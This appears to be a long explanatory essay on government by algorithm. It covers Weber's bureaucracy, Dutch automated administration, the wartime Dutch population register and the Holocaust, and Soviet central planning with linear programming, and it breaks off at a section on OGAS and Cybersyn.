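# The risks of governing societies by algorithm, from rational bureaucracy to AI-enabled totalitarianism

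## Rational bureaucracy and the two fears about government by algorithm

Government by algorithm, also called algocracy, is the use of computer programs to make or shape decisions that public officials once made, such as who gets a benefit, who pays a fine, whose tax return an inspector reads, and whom the police watch. The sociologist A. Aneesh introduced the word "algocracy" in the 2000s to distinguish rule by software from rule by officials and rule by prices, and the philosopher John Danaher later used it for a threat to democratic legitimacy. Most of the worries about algocracy are older than computers and come from arguments about bureaucracy, which is administration by salaried officials who follow written rules, keep files and answer to a hierarchy. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) made the most influential of those arguments.

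### Weber's human machine

Weber saw bureaucracy as one strand of rationalisation, his term for the spread of calculation, formal rules and technical efficiency through social life. Sager and Rosser (2021) recount in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that his wife Marianne published his account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (1921/22), after his death. The account describes an "ideal type", a deliberately sharpened model. Muellerleile and Robertson (2018), in *Digital Weberianism*, quote Weber as saying that the pure form exists "seldom if ever" in the real world.

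Weber sets out the model in the chapter "Bureaucracy" of *Economy and Society*. Law or regulation fixes what each office may do. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials work from written files. They train for the work, do it full time for a salary, and own neither the post nor the money that passes through it. They apply general rules that anyone can learn, and they decide "without regard for persons", so that the same facts lead to the same decision for everyone. Weber contrasted this with older kinds of rule, in which a lord granted privileges and favours individually.

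Weber thought bureaucracy had spread because it was technically better than government by local notables, who worked unpaid in their spare time, or by committees, which lost time to friction and compromise. He held that a trained and disciplined staff was faster, more precise and more continuous than either, and that for complicated work it was often cheaper even than unpaid notables. He compared its advantage to that of the machine over handwork. Capitalist firms in particular wanted officials whose decisions they could calculate in advance. Weber added in a parenthesis that the apparatus also gets in the way of handling each case as its own features require, and much of the later debate is about this problem.

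Weber distinguished two kinds of rationality. A decision is formally rational when it follows from a general rule by steps that anyone could check. It is substantively rational when it serves some value, such as fairness or need, in the case at hand. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) illustrates the difference with Dutch speeding fines. Before a reform in 1990, a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might persuade the prosecutor to reduce the fine. After it, a camera recorded the speed, and driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit brought a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. The new rule is more formally rational, but a driver must pay the full fine even if the sign was missing. Weber expected the two kinds of rationality to conflict and did not think that either could simply prevail. He argued that equality before the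 law requires formal rules, but that people without property gain little from formal equality and will ask the state for substantive justice.

Weber also feared what bureaucracy did to the people inside it. In a speech printed as *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, he granted that no machinery in the world worked so precisely or so cheaply, but complained that it turned people into cogs whose one ambition was to become bigger cogs. A few years earlier, at the end of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, he had written that concern for worldly goods, once a light cloak on the shoulders, had become a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing as hard as steel. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons translated this in 1930 as "iron cage", a phrase that has remained in use.

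Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, argues that the two images have different meanings. A cage confines people but leaves their powers intact, whereas a shell suggests that modern capitalism has produced a new kind of being. Weber was writing about the economic order, and later readers applied the image to government offices. If that application is fair, officials in a cage would recover their judgement once the rules loosened, while officials in a shell might have none left to recover. Baehr also corrects a common reading of Weber's "polar night of icy darkness", a line that critics of bureaucracy like to quote. Weber was worried, but he was describing Germany's prospects after the First World War rather than predicting the future of civilisation, and the standard translation dropped a word meaning "for the time being".

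### Nobody in control, or one person

Two different fears grow out of this account, and writers on AI and government often run them together.

One fear is that nobody is in control, because rules and machines have displaced judgement. Weber's official is a small cog who can neither start the mechanism nor stop it. The political theorist Hannah Arendt gave this condition its best-known name, "rule by Nobody", in a passage from *On Violence* (1970) quoted in Irimia and Foster's *Rule by Algorithm*. She describes bureaucracy there as a system of bureaus in which no one "can be held responsible". Arendt reasoned that if tyranny is government that need not account for itself, rule by nobody is its extreme form, since citizens cannot find anyone to ask. The clerk points to the regulation, the drafter of the regulation to the minister, and the minister to the department's procedures, and the system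 can do harm even if none of them is wicked.

The other fear is that one ruler will control everything because the apparatus obeys perfectly. This fear also draws on Weber, who wrote that because officials serve an impersonal order, the mechanism will work "for anybody who knows how to gain control over it". An occupying army therefore needs to replace only the people at the top. Bismarck spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him, but when he left office he found that they carried on undismayed without him.

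The extreme form of this second fear is totalitarianism. A totalitarian regime seeks to control private life and belief as well as bar political competition, whereas an authoritarian one may leave people alone outside politics. The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), defined totalitarianism by six traits: an official ideology covering all of life, a single party usually under one leader, police terror, a near-monopoly of mass communication, a near-monopoly of weapons, and central direction of the economy. They tied both monopolies to modern technology, which is partly why they considered this kind of regime new. Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), emphasized terror and isolation, by which a regime breaks the ties between people until they cannot act together. She described a card index of the tsarist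 secret police in which a suspect's name was circled and lines connected it to coloured circles for friends and acquaintances. She thought the totalitarian police dreamed of an office wall map that would show everyone's connections at a glance, which she considered technically difficult but not impossible.

Such a map requires what the political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), called legibility, the degree to which a state has simplified and recorded a society so that people at the centre can read and manage it. Fixed surnames, land registers and standard weights all make a society more legible. So do vaccination records and pension accounts, which is why it makes little sense to oppose legibility outright. Scott mainly studied why ambitious state schemes fail, but he treated legibility as a power that rulers may use well or badly. Irimia and Foster see algorithms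 as the latest step in this long history of record-keeping, not as a radical break.

The two fears can conflict, most clearly over how much freedom officials should have. People who fear rule by nobody will want officials to have more discretion to judge how, or whether, a rule applies to the person in front of them, while people who fear a single ruler may want officials to follow the rules strictly, because a rule gives a clerk grounds to refuse a minister. Weber's official owes loyalty to the purpose of the office and not to a master. The master also faces trained staff as a "dilettante facing the expert", and the staff guard their knowledge. Defenders of professional civil services draw on this when they describe bureaucracy as a restraint on rulers. Arendt's history lends them some support, since totalitarian rulers need an obedient apparatus but find its rules a hindrance. As she described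 them, the Nazi and Soviet regimes had no clear hierarchy. They duplicated offices, set agencies against one another and let the leader's will override the law, so officials had to guess what was wanted.

Weber's own example of officials who keep working smoothly under an enemy counts against this. He left open the general question of whether bureaucracies were gaining power, and said it had to be examined country by country. If the restraint lies in the rules, software that applies them exactly might preserve or even strengthen it. If it lies in the people who can refuse to carry out an order, replacing them with software could make both fears come true, because no one at the bottom could use judgement any longer and those at the top could change the program.

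### From the counter to the server

That replacement began decades before the current wave of AI. Bovens and Zouridis traced it in two Dutch agencies, one that paid student grants and one that collected traffic fines, and distinguished three stages.

In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide cases face to face. The staff of the old State Student Grants Department knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They had wide discretion and sometimes used it unfairly. They could award a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw an applicant arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for university.

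Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the step before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject computer-generated proposals. A new student finance law confirmed this "screen-level bureaucracy" in 1986. Clerks typed in the forms, the program calculated the award and printed the decision, and a person assessed the case only if the student formally objected.

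From about 1996, the clerks' jobs began to disappear too. Students entered their own data, other agencies' databases supplied the rest, and the remaining staff designed and maintained systems, managed production or answered questions at a help desk. In this third stage, the system-level bureaucracy, officials handle individual cases only when somebody complains.

By the mid-2010s the third stage was routine in parts of Dutch government. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns people filed each year. The paper limits its claim to "decision factories", agencies that process huge numbers of similar cases. Laws with an if/then structure are easier to put into code than laws that require an official to weigh several interests.

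Discretion moved to the people who turn statutes into software, who have to choose what a vague term means and which databases to connect. The designers of the student grant system chose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it. Such an error affects every student the rule covers, whereas a prejudiced clerk affects only the people that clerk deals with. But because the error is in one place, a single judgment can correct it. Jorna and Wagenaar, whose work Zouridis and colleagues discuss, found that front-line staff keep some hidden discretion, since they can shape the result through the data they enter.

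Zouridis and colleagues judge these agencies faster and in many respects fairer than before, because an individual clerk's prejudices no longer affect who gets a benefit. Earlier research by Groothuis and Svensson, which Bovens and Zouridis cite, found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system, a program that applies coded rules to the facts of a case, supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the support was partial and officials relied on it too heavily. This is an early example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and it suggests that keeping a person somewhere in the process may not be enough. Bovens and Zouridis suspected that the halfway stage, with officials at screens, might be the worst of the three.

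### What an algorithm adds to a written rule

An algorithm is a set of steps for getting from inputs to a result, and a clerk with a rulebook already follows one. Software lets a department apply a new rule to millions of people overnight without hiring or persuading anyone. Because agencies feed data into one another's systems, a mistake also spreads. The Dutch tax office, for example, enters the income figure it settles on into a national database, and other agencies use that figure to set means-tested payments. In some of the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff who withdrew a decision could not delete it and could only attach a note saying that it was wrong.

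Machine learning adds rules that nobody wrote. Developers give a program thousands of past cases, for instance tax returns that inspectors later found to be honest or fraudulent, and the program adjusts numerical weights until its scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. The weights then act as a rule for classifying new returns. But no legislature debated that rule, and it may depend on a combination of traits that no official would have dared to put in a regulation. In *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, a study of crime-prediction software in Berlin, Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021) distinguish such systems from older government computing. The older systems improved the routine application of rules, while algocracy, in their narrower sense of the word, automates the work of professionals, whose trained judgement had seemed hard to reduce to rules.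 Ordinary code can also be opaque. The Dutch child benefit and tax systems did not use machine learning, but after years of patching even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules in them.

Software does not add authority, because a minister or senior manager still has to approve each new system. "The computer decided" is therefore never a full answer to who is responsible. Software also cannot supply facts that nobody recorded, such as the missing road sign, or make an unlawful rule lawful. It may make a rule look more neutral than it is. Muellerleile and Robertson argue that digital administration gets part of its legitimacy from the apparent impartiality of numbers.

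### The arguments the cases test

Ten cases follow, three historical and seven from recent years. Each tests one argument:

- The Dutch population register: records that a decent government collects can become deadly when someone else takes over the state.
- Soviet central planning: no centre can gather and use enough knowledge to run a whole society, with or without computers.
- The Stasi, East Germany's secret police: watching a population damages people and the trust between them, even where it leads to no arrest.
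- Australia's Robodebt scheme: automation lets a government inflict a bad rule on people faster than anyone can stop it.
- The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: citizens cannot contest, and officials cannot correct, decisions that neither understand.
- China's social credit system: a state that scores its citizens can steer everything they do.
- The police data platform in Xinjiang: joined-up data lets a state pick out people for punishment who have committed no crime.
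- Facial recognition in China: AI makes it cheap to prevent protest, and so helps autocrats stay in power.
- The United States since 2025: merging government records can concentrate power in a democracy too, once the officials and rules that kept them apart give way.
- The United Arab Emirates' plan for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement: a ruler who no longer needs human officials loses a check that every earlier ruler faced.

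## The Dutch population register under German occupation

People who warn about government records cite the Dutch population register more often than any other case, as evidence that records outlast the government that collected them. The Dutch had kept population registers for ninety years when the German army invaded in May 1940. Five years later, about three-quarters of the country's Jews were dead, a far higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians still disagree about how much the register contributed to the death toll.

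### Paper people

A population register is updated continuously, unlike a census, which counts people every five or ten years. Residents report each move or marriage, and a clerk changes the entry. Every Dutch municipality had to keep a register from 1850. According to the International Institute of Social History's *HSN Data Sources* (2018), the early volumes gave each household a double page, with everyone's date of birth, occupation and religion. In the late 1930s the municipalities moved to one card per person. The card recorded the person's parents, spouses and children, occupation, nationality, successive addresses, religion and eventually cause of death, according to CBG's *Personal record cards and -lists*.

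H. W. Methorst, head of the Central Statistical Office, and Jacob Lentz, inspector of the population registers, promoted the new card. *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (Methorst and Lentz, 1936) called the register "a collection of paper people" that stood in for the real ones and gave the authorities whatever information they wanted. Two years later, Methorst wrote that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplifying municipal work and helping social research. DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*, drawing on Jurriën Rood's biography of Lentz, reports that Methorst also wanted statistics to serve the "improvement" of the population, a respectable idea at the time.

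The card listed religion largely because it always had. Dutch political parties and much of social life followed denominational lines, so religion probably seemed as ordinary a detail as a person's job. For Jews, the card recorded only whether they belonged to the Portuguese or the Dutch Israelite congregation.

Before the war, nobody in the Netherlands had to carry identity papers. Lentz designed an identity card with a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number. Everyone aged 15 or over had to have one from April 1941 and carry it from January 1942. Jews' cards also had a large "J". Police could check whether a card was genuine against a central registry. The National Holocaust Museum's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* describes the card as harder to forge than that of any other occupied country in Europe. Alice Cohn, a Jewish graphic artist who had fled Germany in 1936, still managed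 to forge it and saved hundreds of people.

### From the register to the trains

The Germans first planned to compile a list of Jews from the existing cards, without asking the Jews themselves. Lentz advised against it, as Tammes (2009) recounts in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden*, a study of registration and the murder of the Jews. Nazi law defined Jews by their grandparents, but the cards showed only congregations, and tracing everyone's descent through older records would take years. So in January 1941 the occupiers issued Ordinance 6/1941, which ordered anyone with a Jewish grandparent to report to the mayor, and Lentz wrote the instructions.

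The register built before the war therefore did not contain the list the Germans needed, but it helped them compile one. Very few people refused to register, because many assumed that officials could find the same facts in government files or synagogue rolls. Once people had reported, clerks marked each person's card in the register with a "J", attached a small clip so that it stood out in the drawer, and kept it up to date.

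About 160,800 people registered, and the Germans counted 140,001 of them as full Jews. By late March 1941, three-quarters of the municipalities with Jewish residents had sent in their forms. Lentz sent corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that submitted forms, most often because a mayor had forgotten to initial a date.

Typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans gave orders to Jews, then copied the forms for the Zentralstelle für jüdische Auswanderung, the German office that organised the deportations. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, notes that the copying took months and that the German security police would not wait for it. They demanded separate lists from the municipalities, province by province, and in 1942 demanded new ones with current addresses. Most provinces had until 15 July to supply theirs,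 in German, in alphabetical order and in five copies. That same month, trains began to leave the Westerbork transit camp for the death camps. Most Jews either received a summons at home or had police come to the address on the card.

On 27 March 1943 a resistance group that included the artists Willem Arondeus and Gerrit van der Veen entered the Amsterdam registry disguised as policemen, sedated the guards and set off explosives among the card cabinets. By the usual estimate, they destroyed about 15 per cent of the cards. The Germans shot twelve of those involved that July. By the time of the raid, the Germans had already deported most of the Jews they would deport, so it could mainly help people who were already in hiding. A British air raid on Lentz's offices in The Hague destroyed most of the original registration forms, but only in April 1944.

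### How much the register explains

The historians Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, compare the three western countries:

| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews at the start of the occupation | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Share killed | 74% | 38% | 25% |
| Who governed | German civilian administration with strong SS influence | German generals | German generals in the north, the French Vichy government in the south |
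| Share of deported Jews whom local police had arrested | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 | 2 in 3 |

In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, a study of how states have misused population data, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) argue that registration played a critical role in the Dutch death rate. As evidence, they say that Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and that the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering. Croes casts doubt on this because about 14,500 German Jews did register, and outside Amsterdam they were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. However, he worked from the registration lists, so his figures exclude anyone who didn't register.

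Tammes tested the argument across 21 countries and regions that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. If killers need a register, the death rate among Jews should be low where there was none. It was low in Denmark, where the Jewish community moved its papers into state archives before German soldiers came looking for them, and most Jews escaped by boat to Sweden after a leaked warning. But in the three other territories without registration, between 90 and 100 per cent died. Where registration came first, the death rate ranged from 18 per cent in Bulgaria to 92 per cent in Kavala, a Greek town under Bulgarian rule. Tammes found no significant effect of registration alone, either between countries or between Dutch municipalities.

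So genocide does not require a list, but the list may still have made a difference in the Netherlands, where the occupiers summoned people by post and tried to remove them with as little disturbance as possible. Tammes himself thinks registration partly explains the high Dutch death toll.

Croes and Tammes also matched the lists from 306 municipalities against a memorial book of the dead. The survival rate among Jews on the lists was 25 per cent in Amsterdam, 24 in Rotterdam, 52 in Enschede and 64 in Tilburg. Clerks had registered Jews in much the same way everywhere, so registration cannot explain these differences. Croes concludes that it cannot explain the low national rate either, but this does not follow, because registration could still have lowered survival in every Dutch town compared with Belgium.

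Belgium is a better objection, because its municipalities also registered Jews. Antwerp hired forty extra staff and copied changes of address into the Jewish register every day. The historian J. C. H. Blom, whose work Croes discusses, put great weight on the Dutch system being more complete and its identity cards being harder to forge, but these are only differences of degree.

Griffioen and Zeller instead emphasize the role of the German police, who had sole charge of deportations in the Netherlands and could proceed by deception. The police handed out tens of thousands of provisional exemptions and withdrew them one by one, and they left Jewish hospitals and orphanages alone for months before emptying them. In Belgium they carried out violent raids from the start, which frightened the remaining Jews into hiding. In France the Vichy government at first had its own police round up Jews, but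 from October 1942, after protests from the churches, it refused to continue mass arrests.

Local police collaboration does not explain the ranking, since French police made the largest share of arrests but France had the lowest death rate. It did matter within the Netherlands, where fewer Jews survived in towns with a larger share of pro-German policemen. Croes suspects that the hunt for Jews in hiding was decisive. One group of 54 Dutch Nazis, the Kolonne Henneicke, caught about 8,370 Jews for bounties. Croes counts at least 12,000 people caught in hiding in the Netherlands, against at most 8,240 in Belgium, where a similar number hid. Griffioen and Zeller think 12,000 is too high. Even if Croes is right, the difference is under 4,000 people, less than 3 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands, while the two countries' death rates differ by over 30 percentage points.

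Far more of the gap comes from how many people hid. About 28,000 Jews hid in the Netherlands, or one in five, compared with 25,000 to 30,000 in Belgium, or around four in ten. Geography is part of the reason, as the Netherlands had little forest and bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. But from mid-1943 between 200,000 and 300,000 Dutch men went underground to escape forced labour, so hiding places existed once there were networks to find them. Those networks grew after the strikes of April and May 1943, too late for most Jews. The chance of being caught also depended on where people hid. JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm, Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014) reports that police in the southern province of Limburg caught about 10 per cent of the Jews in hiding, roughly a third of Amsterdam's rate.

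The register and the identity card probably widened the gap, because they gave the police a current address and made it hard to live under a false name. German deception and the lack of early help also widened it, and nobody has managed to measure how much each factor contributed.

### The dispute over IBM

The American journalist Edwin Black gave technology a larger role in the persecution in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001). IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, leased the Nazi state Hollerith machines, which sorted and counted punched cards. Black argued that IBM's head office in New York knowingly continued this business, and that the machines gave the persecution much of its speed and reach. He contrasted the Netherlands, where Lentz was enthusiastic about the technology, with France, where the official René Carmille sabotaged its use against Jews.

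Historians accept that Dehomag supplied the machines that tabulated German censuses, but they disagree about how much this mattered. Critics such as Michael Thad Allen, a historian of the SS, replied that the murder did not depend on punched cards and that its organisers could manage with ordinary paper files. IBM answered that the Nazi authorities had taken control of Dehomag. Black's French example is also questionable, both because of the Vichy government's role and because Seltzer and Anderson list Carmille among the statisticians whose proposals for collecting new data put Jews at greater risk.

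The Dutch evidence mostly favours the critics. Lentz rented a Hollerith machine to process and count the forms of 1941, but the names and addresses for the deportations came from typed cards and municipal lists. Counting could still do harm, however. The tally showed 18,886 full Jews with non-Jewish spouses, a group the Germans exempted from deportation. Officials thought the number implausible and made these people declare their marriages again, and by late November 1942 only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes suggests that more people might have survived if the statistics had not made officials suspicious.

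### Bauman and the orderly clerk

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued more broadly that the Holocaust depended on modern bureaucratic rationality of the kind Weber had described, and rejected the view that it was a relapse into barbarism. Dividing the work into small tasks distanced each official from the killing. Officials judged their own part by technical standards, such as whether a list was complete, and dealt with neighbours as categories in a file. Bauman thought genocide also required a regime intent on it, but that nothing in the rules of good administration would stop such a regime.

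Lentz resembles the officials in Bauman's book. Seltzer and Anderson compared him with five other statistical officials, two of them American, and concluded that professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism motivated such men more than ideology did.

Historians of the Nazi state have replied that it was nothing like Weber's model of bureaucracy. Like Arendt, Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen described a regime of rival agencies that broke its own rules, and they argued that competition for Hitler's favour drove those agencies to greater extremes. Much of the killing also happened at close range. In the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus, German units and local helpers shot most of the more than two million Jewish victims in or near their home towns. Yehuda Bauer objected that many countries had modern bureaucracies but only one set out to murder every Jew, so ideology must explain more than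 Bauman allowed.

The German authorities in the Netherlands were somewhat disorganized. The security police, the currency police and even a local commandant each demanded their own lists while Lentz was still compiling the central one. The municipal offices that answered them stayed orderly throughout, and Bauman's account fits those offices better than it fits the regime that gave them orders.

### Keeping records out of the wrong hands

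Records can also change hands without a foreign invasion. Seltzer and Anderson document ten cases in which officials misused population data or tried to. In early 1942 the United States Census Bureau lent the army a senior expert to help with the internment of Japanese Americans, and gave it maps showing how many lived on each city block, which was enough detail to guide an operation on the ground. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson found no definitive evidence that the bureau also handed over names, but documents they published in 2007 show that in 1943 it gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. In Rwanda a register from the colonial period classified everyone by ethnicity, and the organisers of the 1994 genocide used it to plan killings.

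Confidentiality laws tend to fail when they are most needed. The US Congress, for example, set aside census secrecy in both world wars. Seltzer and Anderson also recommend keeping records decentralised and cite the modern Dutch register as an example. The same idea appears in current debates over merging government databases. But the Dutch register was already decentralised in 1941, with 1,050 municipal collections, and one ordinance and a diligent inspector were enough to compile a national list from them within months.

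The surest protection is not to record the dangerous fact. But this makes discrimination harder to detect and correct, which is why minorities often want the state to count them. The Dutch seem to have kept religion in the register long after the war, although Seltzer and Anderson write that it was removed shortly afterwards. JTA's *Dutch Ministry Asked to Omit Religion from Population Registry* (1977) reports that the association of Dutch municipalities was still asking the government to drop it that January, after Arab states had begun to demand certificates of non-Jewish origin from Dutch visa applicants.

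## Soviet central planning and the attempt to computerise it

From 1928 the Soviet government tried to run a whole economy from Moscow, which required far more information than the names, addresses and religions that the German occupiers of the Netherlands used to find people. Some economists had already argued that no central office could gather and use enough knowledge to run an economy well. Soviet mathematicians and computer scientists later hoped that better methods and machines would overcome this problem.

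### Balances and targets

The State Planning Committee, Gosplan, planned mainly in physical quantities. For each important product, its staff drew up a "material balance", with expected supply on one side and expected uses on the other. If the two sides differed, the staff raised a target or cut somebody's allocation, but each correction upset other balances. If a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, then another 100 tonnes of steel require 50 tonnes of coal, which require 5 more tonnes of steel, which require 2.5 more tonnes of coal, and so on. Clerks did this work by hand, a method that *Optimizing things in the USSR* calls "kind of a trainwreck". They could not follow such effects through thousands of products, so they usually stopped after a few rounds and left the factories to cope with the remaining imbalances.

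Ministries turned the balances into output targets for each factory. Managers who met their targets earned bonuses and promotion, while those who missed them risked their careers and, under Stalin, their lives. A factory that beat its target could also expect a higher one the next year. So managers understated what they could produce, asked for more materials than they needed, and made whatever counted most towards the total. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014), on Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, gives the example of a manager judged on quantity, who does better with ten million defective products than with 9,999,999 excellent ones.

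The Ryazan region took this to an extreme in 1959. Its party secretary, Alexei Larionov, promised to triple the region's meat deliveries in one year. To meet the target, officials had farms slaughter dairy cows and breeding stock, took animals from households, and bought meat in neighbouring regions. Ryazan reported the promised 150,000 tonnes, and Larionov became a Hero of Socialist Labour. The next year there were so few cattle left that deliveries fell to about 30,000 tonnes. Larionov died that autumn, reportedly by suicide.

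Slate Star Codex nevertheless treats allocation as a deeper problem than gaming, because even a good factory could stand idle without supplies. The economists' debate was also mostly about allocation.

### Prices, knowledge and the computer

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. One of his examples was a planner deciding where to build a railway. Suppose one route needs a tunnel, which takes more steel and engineers, while another goes round the hill and takes more land and fuel. Engineers can list these quantities, but they cannot add tonnes of steel to hectares of land. In a market economy they can compare the costs in money, because buyers who want the steel or land for other purposes have bid up its price. If the state owns all the steel and land, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices, and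 Mises concluded that the planner cannot tell which route is more wasteful.

Other economists replied that a planner could in principle calculate the missing prices by solving a system of equations, one for each good. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve so many equations in practice. In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to avoid solving them. A planning board would start with arbitrary prices, then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus until supply matched demand for every good. Lange later looked back on the dispute in *The Computer and the Market* (1967).

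In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. He granted that if one mind had all the relevant facts, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but argued that no single mind ever has them. A shipper knows that a vessel is about to leave half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle this week. Statistics compiled for a central office combine things that differ in place and quality, and by the time they arrive, the opportunity to act on such facts may have passed.

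Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know why.

Most of Hayek's examples are facts that people could report if asked in time. Later writers in this tradition added what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people can use but cannot fully put into words, such as a steelworker's sense of when the melt is ready. Faster communication helps much more with reportable facts than with tacit knowledge.

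In 1967 Lange replied that a computer could now solve the equations "in less than a second", and he called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. He thought the computer was better in some ways, since it could search for the right prices without putting real businesses through booms and slumps. He also conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still need the market for those. This is a good answer to the objection about solving equations, but it does not answer Hayek's later objection, because Lange did not explain how the numbers in the equations would reach the computer.

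### Kantorovich's two factories

The Soviet Union already had a method for part of the planning calculation. In 1939 the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published the first version of linear programming, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. The method finds the largest possible value of a total, such as output, within a set of limits, when all the relationships between quantities are proportional.

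For a simple example, imagine two factories that make spades. Each spade needs one blade and one handle, and a full day's work at each factory can produce the following:

| | If it makes only blades | If it makes only handles |
|---|---|---|
| Factory A | 600 | 300 |
| Factory B | 300 | 300 |

If each factory makes its own complete spades, A produces 200 and B produces 150, for a total of 350. If A makes only blades and B only handles, they produce 600 blades but only 300 handles, enough for 300 spades. In the best plan, B makes 300 handles while A spends two-thirds of its day making 400 blades and the rest making 100 handles. This yields 400 spades with the same workers and machines.

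The solution also gives "shadow prices", which measure how much an extra unit of each thing would add to the total. Here a handle is worth two blades, because A must give up two blades to make another handle. At those prices, B can work out that it should make handles, even if it knows nothing about A. This is a partial answer to Mises, since the planner has found meaningful prices without a market. Economists around Kantorovich hoped that the state could calculate such prices for the whole economy and then let factories trade at them.

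### Calculating a plan for the whole economy

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long a computer would take to do this for the entire Soviet economy. The best general guarantee for the number of arithmetic steps was roughly proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to decide, m the number of limits on them, and ε the error the planner will accept. For large problems, the work therefore grows roughly as n^3.5.

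The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012, good software could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, though Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan must count each product separately in each place. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion variables. Solving a problem with a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long, so one plan would take 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. As far as anyone knows, calculating only the prices, as Kantorovich's colleagues wanted, would be just as hard.

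Some of Shalizi's assumptions make planning look easier than it is. He ignored when goods are needed, although people need winter coats before winter. He also assumed that the thousandth unit costs as much to make as the first, which is false wherever there are fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, for example, costs much the same with ten passengers as with a hundred. When such costs are common, no general method can quickly find the best plan.

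Other assumptions may overstate the planner's difficulty. The formula is based on the hardest cases, and real economies may be easier to plan because most products use only a few others directly. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that this makes it feasible to balance a detailed national plan by computer. Shalizi replies to arguments of this sort that the problem does not divide neatly, because every industry competes for the same workers. Balancing a plan is also easier than finding the best one. Still, computers have improved since 2012, and it would be unwise to rest the case against planning on a figure that falls as they improve.

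In November 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous problem about linear programming by finding a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, which the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) lists among the company's results in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that under the older guarantees, the number of operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. If an engineer corrected a factory's coal use from 0.5 tonnes to 0.4837, the limit on the computer's work went up, even though the plan covered the same goods. The limit for a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

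This theorem is important, but it does little to solve Gosplan's problem. Shalizi's estimate of a thousand years comes from the number of goods, and precision adds only a logarithmic factor. A strongly polynomial algorithm may still need a number of steps that rises steeply with the number of goods. In practice, linear programming was already fast on the problems that firms and armies used it to solve. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) quotes Huiberts on the simplex method, the standard technique since the 1940s: "nobody's seen it not be fast".

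No algorithm can correct for false data either. Suppose the manager of factory A reports a capacity of 450 blades a day instead of 600. The computer then finds that the best plan is 360 spades, which the manager can meet with a fifth of the day to spare. The calculation is correct, but the country loses 40 spades. Shalizi notes that statistical methods can cope with random errors, but there is "no good mathematical way" to deal with people who lie to the planners.

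Someone also has to decide what the computer should maximise. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions in advance, such as one blade to one handle, but nobody can say how many spades a country needs for each towel. Shalizi points out that a firm can compare products by profit, but a state that sets all the prices cannot use profit as an independent guide. If citizens vote on a summary of the plan, officials must fill in millions of details, and those details also involve choices about who gets what. A dictator cannot have real preferences about millions of goods either, and must leave most of the choices to staff. Shalizi does not think markets are neutral either, because they give more weight to the wishes of people with more money.

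### OGAS and Cybersyn

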